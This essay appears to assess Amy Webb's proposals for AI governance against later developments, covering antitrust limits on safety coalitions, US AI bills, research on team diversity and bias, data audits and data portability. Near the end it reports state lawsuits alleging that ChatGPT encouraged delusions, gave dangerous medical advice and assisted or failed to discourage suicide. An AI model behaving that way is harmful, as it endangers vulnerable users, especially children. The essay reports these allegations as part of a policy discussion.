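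The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which leaves subscribers with less for their money. They object to rivals slowing down together, not to one company doing so by itself. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Webb wants a coalition because that pressure makes a company that slows down alone lose ground, but companies that slow down together could be sued.

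A court may well decide that an essay and some approving replies don't amount to an agreement. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition.

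Hawley has a point, since a conversation about safety could easily turn into one about prices or keeping out newcomers. A waiver might let companies exchange test results and incident reports with a government official in the room, but not agree on when to release products. That would be useful, but it would not bring about the slower pace Webb wants. The plaintiffs themselves say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The safest legal way for rivals to slow down together is therefore a rule that applies to all of them, though Webb hoped a coalition would make such a rule unnecessary.

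The companies also disagree about who should write the rules. According to Garcez, a researcher, in an article from City St George's, a London university, when Amodei, Altman and Hassabis argued over AI governance around the G7 summit in June 2026, they were really arguing about control, meaning who sets the rules, who is excluded and whose infrastructure everyone else will run on. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make it harder to legally stop the release of a dangerous model than under current law. If he is right, even a company known for caution will ask for weaker rules than its critics think necessary, and a coalition of such companies would probably do the same.

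### Money and expertise in Washington

Webb wants the federal government to ease the pressure from investors by adopting a coherent AI strategy and putting tens of billions of dollars into basic research. She also wants the people who write policy and budgets to have a working knowledge of AI, and ideally some technical expertise, and the government to pay enough to attract them. Pay may be the hardest part, because most civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 and the companies offer good AI researchers several times that.

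President Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, a few weeks before the book came out. It directed agencies to prioritize AI research, open government data to researchers and support training. It came with no new money, so it only nominally met Webb's demand for a strategy.

The closest proposal to Webb's came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired. In 2021 it recommended raising federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and founding an academy to train technical staff for the government. Congress passed a law to coordinate AI research, but spending has stayed far below that figure and the academy doesn't exist. President Biden's 2023 executive order began a drive to hire AI specialists and required developers of the most powerful models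 to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

His AI Action Plan followed that July. It is a national strategy, with sections on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. It supports research into how AI models work and how to control them, and it proposes lending AI specialists from one agency to another. Webb might like its aim of removing regulation, but she might not like its aim of winning the AI race. The plan had no budget of its own, and in the same year the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, a main source of money for basic computer science, by more than half.

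Congress has since turned from AI research to regulation. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. It called for independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, with more duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

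*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Money for basic research | Technical expertise in government | Safety above speed |
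|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, February 2019 | A priority, but no new money | Support for training | No duties for companies |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Supports research, but has no budget | Agencies would share specialists | Favors speed, with some research on control |
| FRONTIER Act, revised 2026 | Not a main provision | New regulator, but outside organizations do the testing | Government can block a model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
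| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Not a main provision | New regulator, but outside organizations do the testing | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Not a main provision | Government evaluators work inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The bills would require much of the caution Webb asked for, but through the kind of regulation she opposed. SAFE would go furthest by letting the government limit the growth of a model's capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which, as Hashim and colleagues point out, could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It also depends the most on Webb's ideas about expertise and pay, because evaluators who can't follow what a company's engineers are doing would be of little use inside its offices.

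None of the bills centers on the research program. Tens of billions of dollars would also buy less influence now than in 2019, because the largest companies spend hundreds of billions a year on data centers and equipment. A public laboratory on Webb's budget could not easily match their biggest models, but it could still fund work that the companies have less reason to do, such as independent tests and research on explaining a model's decisions.

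Webb's complaint about slow laws also applies to SAFE. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The White House has moved faster without a new law. Its SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

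## Who builds AI, and what its users can do

Webb also wants to change who designs AI systems, because she thinks products reflect the people who make them. She bases this on Conway's law, an observation about software by the programmer Melvin Conway. In her version, which Goodreads quotes, teams without stated rules make choices that "tend to reflect the implicit values of their tribe." If the members of an AI team have similar backgrounds, they will share assumptions that none of them notices, and the product will work badly for people who don't fit those assumptions.

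Conway himself made the narrower claim that an organization's designs copy the structure of its internal communication, since two pieces of software work together only if the people who write them talk to each other. If a bank's mortgage and credit card departments never talk, its customers will probably end up with two apps and two passwords. *Harvard Business Review* rejected his paper because he had not proved his thesis, and the computing magazine *Datamation* published it in 1968.

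Webb cites later Harvard research as proof of the law. The researchers compared programs written for the same purpose by tightly run companies and by loosely organized open-source groups, and found that the open-source programs were divided into more independent parts. This is good evidence that how a team is organized affects how its software is structured, but Webb needs other evidence to support the claim that affluent men write software that suits affluent men.

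### Who works in AI

Her premise that the people on AI teams are alike is easier to check, at least for gender. Women made up 26% of US hires into AI roles in 2025 and half of hires into other roles, according to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). The trade site CIO Dive reports from the same research that women got 18% of technical staff positions and hold 13% of the top AI leadership jobs at AI companies in 27 countries.

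Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts AI authors and inventors instead of new hires, and finds that women make up about 28% of them in the United States. Women's share has stayed about the same in almost every country since 2010, so whatever the companies have done to raise it since Webb's book came out has had little visible effect.

Webb is also right that the tribes are highly educated. About 42% of the American authors and inventors have doctorates. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, so American teams may be losing some of the variety that immigration used to bring.

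### Biased programmers or biased data

Webb doubts that training sessions on unconscious bias can fix this. She told Christensen that people treat a separate course as something to tick off a list, and compared it to compulsory ethics classes, which don't stop business students from behaving unethically later. She wants companies to hire and promote a wider range of people, and universities to take risks with their courses and give tenure to a broader group. She also wants the companies to audit all the training data in use, publish the problems, fix them, and share the cost of new datasets.

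Webb's hiring remedies assume that bias comes from the builders' backgrounds, while her data remedies assume that it comes from the data, and she tends not to distinguish these claims. One of her examples is Word2vec, a Google program that represents words as numbers based on how people use them. It completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker." It had learned this association from its training text. A more varied team might have caught the problem sooner, or it might have used the same text.

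Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the two explanations in a field experiment. They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write an algorithm that predicts people's math scores from the biographical details in a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a bootcamp at a research university, and the rest were freelancers. Each algorithm then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

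The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The first got training data with realistic gaps in the kinds of people it covered, and the second got data without those gaps. The third got the data with gaps and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth got both of these and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for the gaps. The researchers also had the algorithms score applicants who were identical except for gender.

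Most of the bias came from the data. Better data reduced it, and about a third of the benefit came from the engineers, who worked harder when they had better data. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by making them less erratic. The technical paper helped the engineers who followed it, but most didn't, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

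These results are evidence against the theory that women write fairer code than men, but they suggest another reason to hire more women. Two men were more likely to make similar errors than a man and a woman were. If one engineer's algorithm scores an applicant ten points too high and a colleague's makes the same mistake, averaging the two scores doesn't reduce the error. If the colleague's score is about right, averaging cuts the error to about five points. A mixed team can therefore do better even if none of its members is fairer than the others.

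Only about 5% of the engineers in the experiment were Black or Latino, so it could easily have missed a difference for those groups. The researchers had also already decided what the algorithms should predict, and Webb worries more about who makes that decision. If a company asks for software that finds applicants who resemble its current star engineers, the problem exists before anyone collects data.

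A newer experiment comes closer to testing this. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, had 27 pairs of students decide which features to build into a bank's AI system for approving loans. One proposed feature would have singled out applicants from low-income neighborhoods for extra scrutiny. The 13 pairs with at least one student who identified as LGBTQ+ made an average of 6.92 clearly fair decisions out of 16, compared with 6.50 for the other 14 pairs.

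The title overstates the result. The diverse pairs rejected more of the unfair features (5.23 out of eight, against 4.29), but they gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones (1.69 against 2.21), so they may have been more critical of features in general. The sample was too small for a proper statistical test, and the diverse pairs' net advantage of 0.42 features could easily be chance.

De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes interviewed 25 professionals on AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal for *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026). The interviewees credited diverse teams with spotting bias and questioning assumptions. They had seen the work firsthand, but their accounts don't show whether a more uniform team would have missed the same problems. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) lists homogeneous teams among its warning signs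 and, like Webb, counts differences in experience and perspective, as well as demographics, as diversity.

With chatbots, it's harder to separate people from data, because companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently, by about three to five percentage points. The engineers' choices about how to use the ratings had larger effects. Keeping all the ratings, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than going with the majority did, so a company could recruit a varied group of raters and still lose much of the benefit by using only the majority's ratings.

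The link between AI models and their makers is clearest at the level of countries. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and then to judge how favorable each description was. American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably, while Chinese models working in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favorably. But the same model's ratings shifted with the language of the question, which suggests that the training text matters too. Chinese law also restricts what chatbots may say, so the differences needn't come from the personal opinions of Baidu's employees.

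### Auditing the data

Fixing the data is the better-supported half of Webb's plan. She told Christensen that companies could "turn AI on itself" to find bias in their training sets, and cited IBM's research lab in India, which had looked for gender stereotypes in books shortlisted for the Man Booker Prize between 1969 and 2017.

In *Judging a Book by its Description* (2018), the IBM researchers Madaan, Mehta and colleagues analyzed the Goodreads descriptions of 275 books, rather than the novels themselves. The descriptions mentioned male characters about twice as often as female ones. They tended to present men as rich and women as beautiful, and the men's jobs included doctor and professor while the women's included teacher, nurse and "whore." Some of this may come from whoever wrote the descriptions. The team also built a tool that swaps stereotyped pairs, such as a male doctor and a female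 nurse, but does not swap kings and queens.

A few hundred book descriptions are a very small dataset. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes huge collections such as Common Crawl, the web pages that supplied much of GPT-3's training data, as impossible to audit by hand. Webb proposed an automated audit, so size alone doesn't make her idea unworkable. Access is a bigger problem. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of the training sets for several of their largest models.

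Outsiders can still test what the models produce. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reports such a test, using 1.9 billion data points. The models favored Western and wealthier countries and left-wing politicians, and larger models were more biased than smaller ones. A test like this can show that a model is biased without showing which data caused the bias, so it would still help if companies published what they find in their own datasets, as Webb demands.

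Someone also has to decide what counts as a problem. A novel about a 1950s hospital in which all the nurses are women reflects how things were, and an auditor who changes it is choosing to show how things ought to be instead. Webb's point about narrow groups defining "best" applies to auditors as much as to programmers.

Cowgill and colleagues' result about shared errors implies that if Google, Microsoft and Amazon all train on the jointly funded datasets Webb proposes, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If one company's hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the other two companies' software may do so too. It would be safer for the companies to share the cost of testing for bias than to share training data.

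### What Webb asks of users

Webb told Christensen that once people understand what AI is, they have "no more excuses." She advised them to go through the settings of their email, social media, phones and other connected devices. Before trying an app that compares their face or body with a large set of data, she said, they should find out whether they are helping to train a system. If they let a system recognize them, they should ask where the information goes and why. She also advised them to read the terms of service and stay away if something seems wrong. At work, she said, they should ask themselves whether they have promoted only people who look like them and share their views.

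This is sensible advice, and some of it takes only a minute, but reading the terms of service takes much longer. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The terms of service would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Almost all (98%) missed clauses that required them to give up their first-born child as payment and allowed the company to share their data with employers and the National Security Agency.

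Webb's principle that a third grader should be able to understand an AI company's terms would help users know what they are agreeing to. But someone who understands a bad contract still can't negotiate with Google. She can only refuse, which is difficult if her employer or her child's school uses the service. And a person whose bank screens loan applications with AI may never see the AI company's terms.

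### A record that people own

Refusing would be easier if people could take their data with them. The personal data record Webb describes would include a person's schooling, jobs, arrests, loans, travel, dating, health and shopping. She expects such records to appear in all three of her scenarios because they would make the companies more efficient, so she wants to influence who owns them.

In Webb's optimistic scenario, individuals own their records and the American companies only look after them. In the pragmatic one, people lease their devices from Google or from an alliance of Apple and Amazon, and access to their own records comes with the subscription. In the catastrophic one, the companies own the records, and households become Google, Apple or Amazon families who can't easily leave.

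Webb therefore wants the record to be voluntary, in a standard format, and as decentralized as possible so that nobody has complete control. In *Shaping AI's future*, a review for the Indian newspaper *The Tribune*, Jude calls user ownership one of Webb's most relevant proposals. Ownership would do users little good without the standard format, because someone whose record only Google's software can read would have to stay with Google to use it.

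A single ledger containing someone's medical history, arrests and love life would be very attractive to thieves and governments. Storing it in several places would make theft harder, but it wouldn't stop an employer from asking to see all of it before offering a job, and the applicant would probably agree despite owning the record.

The European Union has a more modest right to move data, under Article 20 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. A runner in Spain who switches fitness apps can ask the old company for her runs and heart-rate readings in a common machine-readable format, or have it send them straight to the new one where this is technically feasible. The right covers only data she provided, which regulators take to include readings from her watch. It doesn't cover the old app's estimate of her risk of heart disease. The new app doesn't have to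 be able to read the file, and the old company doesn't have to delete its copy unless she successfully makes a separate request.

Webb's record would include more data than the EU right covers and would work everywhere, but the EU right is safer in one respect, because it doesn't require people to keep all their personal data in one place. Since 2024, a second EU law, the Digital Markets Act, has required the largest platforms to let users transfer their data continuously and for free. It covers every member of the G-MAFIA except IBM. Google, Microsoft and Facebook had already begun a voluntary project on data transfers in 2018, so Webb's hope that the companies would agree on a standard had some basis, though continuous transfers became mandatory only under the Act.

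### Users as voters and plaintiffs

People who can't change a company's terms on their own can still pressure it together. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

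No court has yet decided whether the states are right. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which users can't do by reading carefully. Many terms of service also require users to give up their right to go to court, but a state that never agreed to those terms generally isn't bound by them.

Candidates of both parties in the November midterm elections campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well, and thought this made strong AI legislation much more likely.

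Polls suggest that voters support such legislation. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely US voters, 72% wanted AI companies to bear responsibility for the harm they cause, while 15% preferred to limit that responsibility to real negligence and fraud. The Institute campaigns for stricter rules and wrote the statements that respondents chose between, so the true gap may be smaller, but only a very large bias would reverse the result.

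Users don't always push for caution, however. The chatbot subscribers who went to court in September were objecting to a slowdown.
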